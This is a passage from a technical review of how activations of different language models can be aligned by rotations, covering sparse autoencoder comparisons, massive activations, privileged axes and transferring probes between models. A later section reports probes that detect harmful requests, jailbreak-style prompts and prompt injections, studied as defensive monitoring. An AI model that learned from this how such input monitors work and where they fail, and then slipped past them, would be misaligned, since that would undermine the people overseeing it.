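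A Procrustes fit can produce such a match even when the two models' representations of individual inputs don't correspond. The few directions that hold most of the variance tend to dominate X'Y even with shuffled pairs, so a fit to the wrong pairs still tends to map one model's high-variance directions to the other's. It is unknown how much this alone would raise the scores on Pythia.

Other experiments suggest that a good reconstruction is weak evidence about features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and on a copy with all weights except the embeddings replaced by random numbers. The SAEs explained 0.70 to 0.82 of the variance on the real model and 0.63 to 0.80 on the random one, although the two sets of features had little in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues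 (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions.

### Which inputs activate a feature

A better test is whether a feature fires on the same inputs in both models. The study ran one model's SAE on that model's own activations and on another model's rotated activations, then correlated the two sets of firing strengths for each feature. This comparison does depend on the pairing of inputs. On Pythia, the average correlation at each point in the residual stream was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards.

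This is the study's best evidence that the models share some content, because a rotation that matched only the shapes of the two clouds would not be expected to make the same features fire on the same words. Chance is unlikely to explain the result if the fit used all 65,536 tokens in the Pythia sample, or 128 per dimension, although neighbouring tokens are not independent.

But the agreement is far from complete. A correlation of 0.25 means that a feature's firing in one model explains about 6% of the variance of its firing in the other, and a correlation of 0.44 means about 19%. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15% to 51%. These figures may understate what the models share, because most features are inactive most of the time and a small error in the activation can change whether a feature fires. Even so, they don't support the claim that two Pythia models have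 the same features up to a rotation.

McCann also tested whether the bracket models use their components in the same way. The test replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its average and measures how much worse the model becomes. The effects in the first model then serve as predictions for the corresponding components in another. Before seeing the results, McCann set a pass mark of 0.99 for the correlation between predicted and measured effects, but the four pairs of models reached only 0.52 to 0.69. With ten components, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only one pair clearly exceeded that.

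The weights didn't match either. If one model were a rotated copy of the other, rotating its weights and reordering its heads and neurons would reproduce the other's weights. The best alignment McCann found still had an error about 280 times the limit set in advance. Neither failure proves that the activations contain different information, because different sets of weights can compute the same function and the search may have paired some components wrongly. But both failures count against the stronger claim that the models share mechanisms, and they occurred in models given the same input and output weights.

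### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann began by training a separate SAE on each model and, for each decoder direction, finding the most similar one in another model's SAE, without any rotation. On Pythia, the average cosine between a direction and its best match was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann concludes that the two SAEs' decoders agree, while their encoders need rotated inputs.

This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the second model's activations are the first model's rotated by R, and the SAEs have found the models' real features, then the second dictionary should also be the first one rotated by R. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones, the number of features in each Pythia SAE, has a cosine of about 0.16. A match above 0.9 before rotation should therefore be impossible. Rotating the decoders would also destroy the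 match, since R sends almost every direction to one nearly perpendicular to it.

Shared random starting weights in the SAEs could explain this. If every SAE began with the same decoder and training moved it only slightly, the directions would match regardless of what the models had learned. Suppose two matching directions start out identical, and training then moves each one in an unrelated way until it has cosine c with the starting direction. The cosine between the two final directions is then c². A value of 0.92 requires c to be about 0.96, so each direction would have turned by only 16 degrees.

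Korznikov and colleagues show that such small movements are plausible. After 5% of training, an SAE on Gemma-2-2B had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. In another experiment, they kept every direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training, and explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the encoder can combine them to approximate almost any activation, even if the directions are nearly random. Two nearly identical dictionaries could therefore reconstruct the activations of two differently oriented models, as long as each had its own encoder. McCann's Pythia SAEs were also trained on a sample of only 65,536 tokens, compared with 500 million in the Gemma experiments, which makes it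 more plausible that their decoders had not moved far.

However, McCann doesn't say whether the SAEs started from the same weights, so this remains a hypothesis. Results from SAEs trained on a single model give it some indirect support. When researchers at EleutherAI changed only the random starting weights of an SAE, they found that about 53% of the features had a counterpart. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Smaller dictionaries agree more. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching directions was 92% with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. McCann found a match for at least 99% of features at intermediate layers of different Pythia models. The criteria for a match differ, and McCann's threshold, a cosine of 0.5, is lenient. Even so, it would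 be odd for SAEs on different models to agree more closely than SAEs on the same model unless they had something else in common, such as their starting weights.

### Steering vectors

If the rotation account is correct, a steering vector from one model should work in another after the same rotation. McCann recommends rotating vectors as a practical fix, but also lists their transfer among the predictions that could prove the account wrong if they fail. The experiments tested only unrotated vectors.

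In the bracket models, a vector that shifts the nesting depth worked as well in the other models as in the original, because the shared output weights fix the direction that represents depth. A second vector, which suppresses the signal that a string is invalid, needed about four times the strength in the other models. A third reduced accuracy in the other models at a strength that had no effect in the original. On Pythia, McCann built three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and describes the transfer of all three as inverted.

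That description goes beyond what was measured on Pythia, which was the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without steering. The divergence was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the receiving model as in the original. But KL divergence is never negative, so it measures how much the output changed but not in which direction. A vector meant to make text more positive could have made it more negative, or could have disrupted the model. If the rotation were uniformly random, we would expect disruption, because the copied vector would be nearly perpendicular to the one that would work in the receiving model. Inversion would require the two vectors to point in roughly opposite directions.

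Murphy and Brostow found that rotations fitted to ordinary activations carried steering effects between the language models they tested, which makes McCann's prediction more plausible. A similar test on the Pythia seeds would need to compare the rotated vector with the receiving model's own vector and with a randomly rotated one, and to measure both the intended effect and the total change in the output.

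### What would make the case

The missing controls would be easy to run, since all the models are small and public. The most important is to fit the rotation to shuffled pairs of inputs and run the SAE again. If explained variance on Pythia still reached 0.85, the score would be almost no evidence of shared features. A second control would replace the Pythia activations with noise of the same mean and covariance, to show how much of the score depends on those statistics alone. Both controls should use text that was not used to fit the rotation or train the SAE. The Procrustes residual on the same text would directly measure how closely the paired activations agree.

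Lan and colleagues match features by how similarly they fire on the same tokens, although McCann lists their work among studies that rely on the cosine between decoder directions. They then compare the arrangement of the matched directions in the two models, using measures that ignore rotation, and repeat the comparison with shuffled pairs. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a version of CCA gave 0.70 for the matched features and 0.009 for the shuffled pairs. This is good evidence of a shared arrangement, but only among the features that passed their filters, typically about a fifth of the total.

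The symmetry of the residual stream requires the same rotation at every layer, but McCann fitted a new one at each layer. Another test is therefore to check whether a rotation fitted at layer 2 also aligns the activations at layer 4. Success would be much stronger evidence for a common change of basis than a good fit at each layer separately. Failure would suggest that the fitted maps partly compensate for differences in what the layers compute.

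Resolving the decoder puzzle requires SAEs with independently chosen starting weights. If shared starting weights caused the high cosines, the cosines between these SAEs should be much lower when measured without a rotation. If the models also had the same features, many directions should match after the rotation, although probably not all, because even SAEs trained on a single model differ considerably in the directions they learn.

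Even matching directions may affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have a high cosine similarity. On Pythia, this would mean removing a feature from one model and its rotated counterpart from another, then checking whether the same predictions change. McCann has released the code and asked for a replication on larger models, but no replication or published reply seems to have appeared.

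## Where transformer activations are not related by a rotation

Two Pythia models would differ only by a rotation if training always produced the same network in a random orientation. In practice, models differ greatly in scale, some coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from the rest, and one model may represent something that the other lacks or arranges differently. Some of these differences raise the Procrustes residual, but others lower it and make a poor match look excellent.

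### Unequal scale

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how widely activations spread among texts with the same label, such as positive reviews. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, so the standard deviation in Gemma is roughly 700 times as large. If one model's activations were an exact rotated copy of another's, scaled up 700 times, the best rotation alone would leave 99.7% of the variation in the larger activations unexplained, but adding a single scale factor would remove the error.

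It can't remove an error that comes from stretching some directions more than others. Suppose we obtain Y by stretching the i-th principal direction of X by a positive factor aᵢ and then rotating the result. If vᵢ is that direction's share of the variance in X, the best rotation and rescaling have an explained variance of

(v₁a₁ + … + v_d a_d)² / (v₁a₁² + … + v_d a_d²).

This equals 1 only if all the factors are the same. In the stretched cross, the long axis has 80% of the variance and a factor of 1, and the short axis has 20% and a factor of 2. The formula gives 1.2²/1.6, the same 90% as before.

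Each factor is weighted by the variance in its direction, so the directions with the most variance largely determine the result. Suppose one direction holds 97% of the variance in X, and Y doubles it but leaves all the others alone. The best overall scale is 1.97, which suits the large direction but makes every other direction almost twice as large as it should be. The map therefore explains 99.3% of the variance in Y overall, but only 6% of the variance outside the large direction.

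### Massive activations

A single direction can hold most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance in the largest principal component in the middle layers of ten language models. It was 70% in Gemma-2-9B, 96% in Pythia-1.4B, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The cause is *massive activations*, very large values that early feed-forward layers write to a few coordinates at a few token positions, typically including the first. These values hardly depend on the text, and they make attention heads attend to those positions regardless of what the tokens mean.

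Once these values appear, the residual stream carries them through the later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without residual connections, they still arise in early layers but mostly fail to spread. Other architectural changes may not remove them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small transformers were given a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the outlier reappeared inside that channel. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports that two components held at least 98% of the variance in the middle layers of four transformers, but only 10% to 20% in Mamba, a language model that uses a running state instead of attention.

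A rotation can always map one model's dominant direction onto the other's. Suppose this direction holds a share w of the variance in both models, and the two models' activations along it vary together across the anchors, while everything else is unrelated. With enough anchors to make chance correlations negligible, cos θ equals w. The explained variance is then 94% for w = 0.97 and 99.8% for w = 0.999, although the models share only one direction.

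The dominant direction may have little to do with meaning. If the anchors are single tokens, it may only reflect a spike that both models have at the start of each text. If each anchor is an average over all the tokens in a prompt, averaging divides the spike by the number of tokens, so the direction mostly measures prompt length.

Delisle and Tan show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain almost all of the total variance and still miss much of the variance outside the largest component. Their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. When an SAE reconstructs the largest component almost perfectly, the share it misses of the remaining variance is the total share it misses divided by 1 − w, where w is the largest component's share of the total variance. The same problem may affect McCann's results. Delisle and Tan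 also tested a version of Pythia-70m, whose largest component held more than 78% of the variance in the middle layer. If McCann's sample included the tokens with massive activations, an explained variance of 0.85 after rotation could mean that the SAE missed two thirds of the variance outside the largest component.

Leaving out the first token is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't always work. It reduced the largest component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) also dropped the last token when it was punctuation or a special token, because such tokens had inflated its results. A more reliable remedy is to remove the largest component from both models' activations, fit the rotation to the rest, and report the two parts separately. Delisle and Tan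 removed the component for SAEs and added it back after reconstruction. The error outside the component fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models tested.

Whitening, which relates Procrustes alignment to CCA, divides each activation's projection onto a principal direction by the standard deviation along that direction. To map from one model to the other, we whiten with the first model's statistics, rotate, and reverse the whitening with the second model's statistics. This can undo any linear stretching, but directions that are mostly noise influence the rotation as much as those that carry most of the signal.

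Whitening also needs many anchors, because small samples underestimate the smallest variances. If the activations of a model of width 4,096 had a variance of 1 in every direction, the smallest variance in a sample of 5,000 anchors would be only about 0.009, and whitening would wrongly enlarge that direction about tenfold. With 100,000 anchors, the smallest variance would be about 0.64 and the enlargement only 25%. With fewer anchors than dimensions, some variances are zero, so full whitening is impossible. Adding a constant to all the variances before dividing limits this enlargement but leaves some of the stretching in place.

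### Privileged axes

A few coordinates of large transformers have massive activations, with values up to 20 times those of any other. These are also surprising because, if the orientation of the residual stream were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√d of its magnitude in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, call a basis *privileged* if its axes are more likely to carry information than random directions.

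They tested for one with *kurtosis*, a measure of how often extreme values occur. The coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction are almost normally distributed, which gives a kurtosis of 3. The activations of a transformer with 200 million parameters had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

To find the cause, they first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. Rounding errors weren't responsible either, since randomly rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every block. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the blocks computed. When each block had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed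 as well as the original, so transformers don't need privileged axes.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when they trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing their sizes, which effectively eliminated the outliers. These results are strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, at least in the small models tested.

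Some newer models are trained with Muon instead of Adam, and the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts its steps along the singular directions of the gradient matrix. Rotating that matrix rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon should not favour particular coordinates, although developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam. Direct evidence is still scarce. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and Adam on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two. However, fine-tuning is a weak test because a model may keep the axes it acquired in pretraining.

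De Varda and colleagues tested whether the coordinate axes of different models correspond. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation between Pythia-160M and other models averaged 0.27, and fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's activations. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs, including a pair of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. A rotation chosen to maximise the correlations produced much higher ones than the original axes did. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the original axes over random ones grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end.

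Procrustes can still find a good fit when activations have privileged axes, because its search includes every reordering of the coordinates. But privileged axes weaken Kornblith and colleagues' argument that separate training runs should differ by arbitrary rotations and not by arbitrary stretching. That argument depends on training treating all directions alike. Under Adam, two runs could enlarge different coordinates by different amounts, and no rotation would undo this.

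Normalisation steps add smaller exceptions. LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates before any block uses it, so two models can differ in that average without any effect on their behaviour. The difference still counts towards the Procrustes residual, but subtracting each activation's own average before the fit removes this contribution.

The learned gains matter if a researcher takes activations after normalisation instead of from the residual stream. Consider two networks with identical behaviour and two equally variable coordinates. The first has gains of 1 and 1. The second has gains of 2 and 0.5, and its next-layer weights compensate for the difference. By the stretching formula, the best rotation and rescaling reproduce 74% of the variance. Reading the activations before the gains are applied, or folding the gains into the next layer's weights, restores the match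 to 100%.

### Different widths, tokenisers and training data

An exact isometry is impossible if one model's activations span more dimensions than the other model has. Padding the smaller model's activations with zeros makes the calculation possible, but they still span too few dimensions for an exact match. This may matter little in practice. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, padded the outputs of 14 image networks, whose widths range from 256 to 1,408, and fitted maps between them on photographs of some people before testing on others. Without a map, the nearest ALIGN vector (width 640) to a CLIP vector (width 512) showed the right person 0.2% of the time on one dataset. After a rotation, it did so 94.6% of the time. For two pairs of specialised face networks on the same dataset, an unrestricted linear map did slightly worse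 than a rotation in one case (97.6% against 98.5%) and better in the other (83.7% against 78.0%).

Language models with different tokenisers divide the same text at different points, so many tokens have no exact counterpart. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case, models trained separately on a single language each. Linear CKA between their final layers averaged 0.76 for translated sentences and 0.36 for words matched by an alignment program. Shuffled pairs gave 0.18 for sentences and 0.03 for words. Some of the difference between sentences and words must come from translation, since words often lack exact equivalents. For two models that process the same text, averaging activations over a sentence or comparing only tokens that end at the same character avoids most mismatches.

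Depth causes a similar problem. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* concludes that matching layer k of one model with layer k of another is not meaningful, because even the transformers' middle layers looked unlike one another. It also shows that a varied set of anchors can exaggerate agreement. Across ten text categories, the patterns of similarity between categories had an average correlation of 0.914 between models. Every model placed code and multilingual text far from everything else, and without these two categories the correlation fell to 0.808, barely significant against shuffled labels (p ≈ 0.048).

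Models trained on different data may also learn different features. If only one model represents a property, no map between the models can add it to the other. Zhou and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and found that their similarity depended on how close the languages were. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and it tended to fall as the syntax of the two languages diverged. CKA also rose with the amount of training data, so some failures of alignment may reflect poorly trained models as much as real differences in content.

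Research on word embeddings ran into this problem earlier, since its methods assume that the embeddings of two languages are *isomorphic* (related by a linear map). *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) explains that this assumption matters even more for methods that work without a dictionary, because they have no word pairs to correct a bad match. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (*IsoVec*, 2022) traced faulty translations to the embeddings themselves rather than the method of fitting the map. They added a measure of isomorphism to the training objective, which produced better translation dictionaries even when the training texts came from different domains or the embeddings from different algorithms. Only those who train the model can use this remedy. Zhou and colleagues propose something similar for languages with little data, training each new model so that a rotation can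 align it with an established one.

### Curved features and nonlinear maps

Some features don't lie along a single direction. De Varda and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation can align two models that use the same shape for a feature, but it can't turn one shape into another. Suppose one model places the seven days evenly around a circle and the other places them evenly along a line. A nonlinear function can convert either arrangement into the other, but the best linear map reproduces only 66% of the variation in the line from the circle, and 33% of the variation in the circle from the line.

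It is unclear how often this happens in large models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists nonlinear representations in small networks, but none that a pretrained language model has been shown to use. The circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week isn't a clear exception, because it lies in a plane that a linear map can find.

A more direct test is whether nonlinear maps between models predict activations better than linear ones. Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences per language pair and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table gives averages over 36 language pairs. The last column shows how often the nearest activation belonged to the correct translation.

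| Map | Mean squared error | Correct translation nearest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Linear map with offset | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 0.456 | 80.9% |

The linear map's error was more than a third lower than the rotation's, but the neural network did not reduce it further. This is some evidence that curvature matters little in the mapping between these models' activations, although a larger network trained on more data might have fit nonlinear structure that this one did not.

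Stretching explains only part of the gap between the rotation and the linear map, because a linear map can also shrink its predictions towards the mean when the match is uncertain. If paired directions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.7, a rotation leaves an error of 2 − 2(0.7) = 0.6 times the variance, while a linear map that multiplies the prediction by 0.7 leaves 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 times the variance.

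The rotation nevertheless found the right translation most often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other maps reduce the error by rescaling some directions more than others, which distorts the angles used in the search. Achara and colleagues improved retrieval with a nonlinear step, but they trained it to increase agreement in direction, which retrieval measures, rather than to minimise the squared error. After rotating all the models into a common space, they applied a small neural network that moves each activation towards the average direction for the same input, with a penalty for moving too far.

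A sufficiently flexible map between two models can succeed even if they have little in common. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for maps between a neural network and an algorithm it might implement. Researchers test such a map by swapping part of the mapped activations between two inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the network's task, some nonlinear map passes this test perfectly.

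Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps passed even where the assumptions failed. They took Pythia models with random, untrained weights and tested them for an algorithm that works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy, although the models could not do the task. Linear maps came close to this only in fully trained models. Allowing only linear maps would avoid the problem but miss any information that a model encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

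The same problem arises between two language models. If every input produces a different activation in model A, some function maps each of those activations to the one the same input produces in model B. Testing on new inputs rules out a map that has only memorised the pairs, and Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee success on such inputs. But a powerful map could also recover the text from A's activations and then do B's computation itself, so it would predict new activations well even if the two models organised the information in entirely different ways.

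### Telling the failures apart

To help identify the cause of a poor fit, one can fit a rotation, a scaled rotation, a linear map and a nonlinear map to the same anchors and compare their errors on held-out anchors.

| Result on held-out anchors | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A scale factor greatly improves the rotation | Different overall scale, or a weak match that favours shrinking | Normalise both models and check the correlations |
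| A linear map beats the scaled rotation | Stretching, or some directions matching better than others | Fit the map in both directions |
| A linear map works in one direction only | One model holds information that the other lacks | Use the map only in the direction that works |
| A nonlinear map beats the linear one | Differently curved features, or a map that does the computation itself | Repeat the test with an untrained source model |
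| Every map fails | Wrong layer, mismatched tokens, too few anchors or different content | Change one of these at a time |

The second row has two explanations, which we can tell apart by comparing regression slopes along a pair of matched directions. If the second model doubles the activations along a direction, the slope is 2 from the first model to the second and 0.5 in reverse, so their product is 1. If the variances are equal but the correlation is only 0.5, both slopes are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. The product equals the squared correlation, so a value near 1 indicates stretching and a low value indicates a poor match.

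When every map fails, the anchors may be the cause, since they determine a rotation only within the subspace they span, as *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) also notes. To check this, we can project both models' held-out activations onto the subspaces spanned by the fitting anchors. If most of the error disappears, more anchors should help, but if it remains, the models probably differ.

The total error can still hide a failure in the low-variance directions, so it helps to sort the target model's principal directions by variance, divide them into bands and compute the explained variance in each. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested six language models and found that the top quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variance across 20,000 ordinary sentences. Ridge regression compressed the lowest quarter about seven times as strongly as the highest. It predicted held-out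 activations better than a rotation did, but transferred probes less accurately.

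## Carrying a probe through a rotation

A probe depends on only one of the directions that contribute to a map's prediction error, so some of that error may not affect it. The exact rule for carrying a probe from one model to the other shows which errors do.

### Probes and steering vectors

Let x and y be the centred activations of models A and B for the same input, written as row vectors. We use the anchors to fit a forward map F, so that y ≈ xF, and a reverse map G, so that x ≈ yG.

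A steering vector v shifts the activation. Since (x + v)F = xF + vF, the corresponding shift in model B is vF.

A probe turns an activation into a score. On model B we have y but not x, so we estimate x as yG and apply the probe to the estimate:

xw ≈ (yG)w = y(Gw).

The weights for model B are therefore Gw. Sadeghi and Becker write activations as columns, so their version of this rule multiplies w by the transpose of the reverse map.

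Suppose model B has the same activations as model A, except that the second coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), because a shift in the second coordinate must also double. The probe x₁ + x₂ on A becomes y₁ + y₂/2 on B, with weights (1, 0.5). If we transformed the probe like a steering vector, its weights would be (1, 2) and its score would equal x₁ + 4x₂, which gives the second coordinate four times the weight it should have.

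The two rules give the same vector when the map Q is orthogonal. The inverse of Q is then its transpose, so G = Q' and the carried probe is Q'w. Carrying w forward as a steering vector gives w'Q, which has the same entries written as a row.

The rules come from Chen, Merullo and colleagues' *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They needed both rules to move a sparse autoencoder between models. The encoder's weights go through the reverse map because they detect features, and the decoder's weights go through the forward map because they write features. They trained the two linear maps together, with a penalty that made each nearly undo the other. On eight classification tasks, probes transferred from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m were on average about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160m.

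Carrying a probe by the wrong rule can make it nearly useless. Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between three models and used them to carry probes for truthfulness and sentiment. Probes carried into Gemma-3-12B by the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance, while those carried by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17%.

A rotated vector can be used for both probing and steering, but it may work as a probe and still fail to steer. Chen and colleagues carried steering vectors that change the language of a model's answers between models, and these worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Alpman and Altun limited their study to probes after preliminary attempts to write rotated activations into the receiving model failed their criteria. Zhou and colleagues had more success. When they inserted rotated activations from an English model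 into a German one, the German model usually completed a factual sentence with the English model's answer.

### Folding the map into the probe

The full calculation includes the two models' mean anchor activations, m_A and m_B. For an uncentred activation y of model B, the estimated activation of model A is m_A + (y − m_B)Q'. Applying the original probe to this estimate gives

s = y · ŵ + b̂, with ŵ = Q'w and b̂ = b + m_A · w − m_B · ŵ.

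We compute ŵ and b̂ once and can then discard Q and model A. Like a native probe, the carried probe needs one dot product per score. For a model of width 4,096, the weights take up 16 kilobytes. Alpman and Altun measured under 0.004 milliseconds per score on an ordinary processor, compared with 42 milliseconds for a small text classifier.

Any linear map, including one fitted by ridge regression, can be folded into the probe in this way, but a nonlinear map has to run on every prompt. If the fit includes a positive scale factor, all scores change in proportion, so the AUROC stays the same.

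### Thirty pairs of models

Alpman and Altun carried probes between six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, two Qwen models and two Gemma models. That makes 30 pairs, counting each direction separately. They fitted each rotation to 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and took the activation of the prompt's last token at 60% of each model's depth. Fixing the depth in advance avoids the inflated scores that come from searching over layers.

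The table gives median AUROCs for mean-difference probes. The first 12 pairs involve only Qwen and Gemma models, and the other 18 involve Llama or OLMo. Despite its name, the XSTest probe was trained on prompts from a different dataset, JailbreakBench, which made it harder to transfer.

| Task | Native, first 12 pairs | Carried, first 12 pairs | Above-chance retention | Carried, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
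| hh-rlhf: harmful or harmless request | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| XSTest: unsafe request or safe one with alarming words | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.965 |
| TruthfulQA: true or false answer | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.805 |
| MATH-500: hard or easy problem | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.765 |

These results are strong for probes trained without any labels from the target model. The carried probes also outperform relative representations, the method that Bakker and Louizos use.

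Retention is measured relative to the native probe, so a weak native probe can make it look better than it is. On TruthfulQA, the native mean-difference probe is weaker than native logistic regression, and the carried probe keeps only 74% of the logistic regression's advantage over chance. The result also depends on depth. At 50% of the models' depth instead of 60%, the carried TruthfulQA probe falls to 0.667 on the first 12 pairs, while the native one still reaches 0.808. MATH-500 has only 108 test problems. Alpman and Altun matched the lengths of its hard and easy problems to within 15%, but length alone still predicted difficulty with a score of about 0.6.

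A high AUROC could mean that the probe only detects certain words. To test this, the study compared the probe with two classifiers trained only on the text, one using word frequencies and the other using MiniLM, a small model that turns sentences into vectors. For prompt injections (instructions planted in a prompt to take control of the model), both classifiers reached 0.996 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, slightly better than the carried probe's 0.990. On XSTest, however, the word-frequency classifier scored 0.59 and the MiniLM classifier 0.73, against 0.97 for the carried probe.

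They then wrote 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The word-frequency classifier flagged 22 of them, MiniLM flagged 43 and the carried probe flagged none. Adding 100 harmless words to an attack lowered MiniLM's detection rate by 84 percentage points and the probe's by 3. The carried probe evidently uses more than vocabulary. But the 100 prompts were synthetic, and the comparison did not include a large language model prompted to classify the inputs, which would be a much stronger baseline.

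The practical value of a carried probe depends on how many labels it replaces. A native probe needed at most 4 labelled prompts to match it on XSTest, about 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. These numbers are rough, since a second run gave 28 for hh-rlhf and 13 for TruthfulQA. Anyone who can label a hundred prompts, or who still has the original training prompts, will usually do better with a native probe. Alpman and Altun recommend transfer when the original prompts are deleted, confidential or held by another company.

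Combining the carried direction with labels from the target model helped less than expected. A probe that started from that direction and was adjusted with up to 16 labels beat both the carried probe and the native one by the required margin on only one of four tasks.

### A better fit and a worse probe

Alpman and Altun also carried the same probes with more flexible maps, all fitted from the target model to the source, as the probe rule requires. One was kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that predicts from an input's similarity to the anchors. Another was a neural network that corrected the rotation's output, and a third was a neural network that learned the whole map from scratch. The table gives results for up to 20,000 anchors. The two fit columns use 1,000 held-out sentences, and the AUROCs are averages over the four tasks.

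| Map | Explained variance, 20,000 anchors | Cosine with true activation, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation with scale factor | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Rotation with neural correction | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
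| Neural network from scratch | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

Probes carried through the rotation perform best, even though it fits worse than the other maps. Adding a scale factor closes about two fifths of the gap in explained variance without changing the AUROC, so part of the rotation's poor fit is irrelevant to probes. But the cosines, which don't depend on scale, are also higher for the flexible maps. Too little data doesn't explain the result either, since the rotation still gives the best probes with 33 times as many anchors.

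A map can fit better and transfer worse. This can happen with ridge regression because it shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones. Suppose two models have identical activations with two independent coordinates, whose standard deviations on the anchors are 2 and 0.5. With a penalty of 1 per anchor, ridge regression multiplies each coordinate by v/(v + 1), where v is its variance. The variances are 4 and 0.25, so it multiplies the first coordinate by 4/5 and the second by 0.25/1.25 = 1/5.

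If harmful prompts exceed harmless ones by 1 on both coordinates, with the same standard deviations within each class, the mean-difference probe is (1, 1). Its AUROC is 0.75 if the scatter is normally distributed. A rotation leaves the probe intact. Ridge regression turns it into (0.8, 0.2), which relies mainly on the noisier coordinate, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. Shrinking both coordinates equally would not have changed the AUROC, but ridge regression shrinks the second coordinate more because it contributes little to the error on the anchors.

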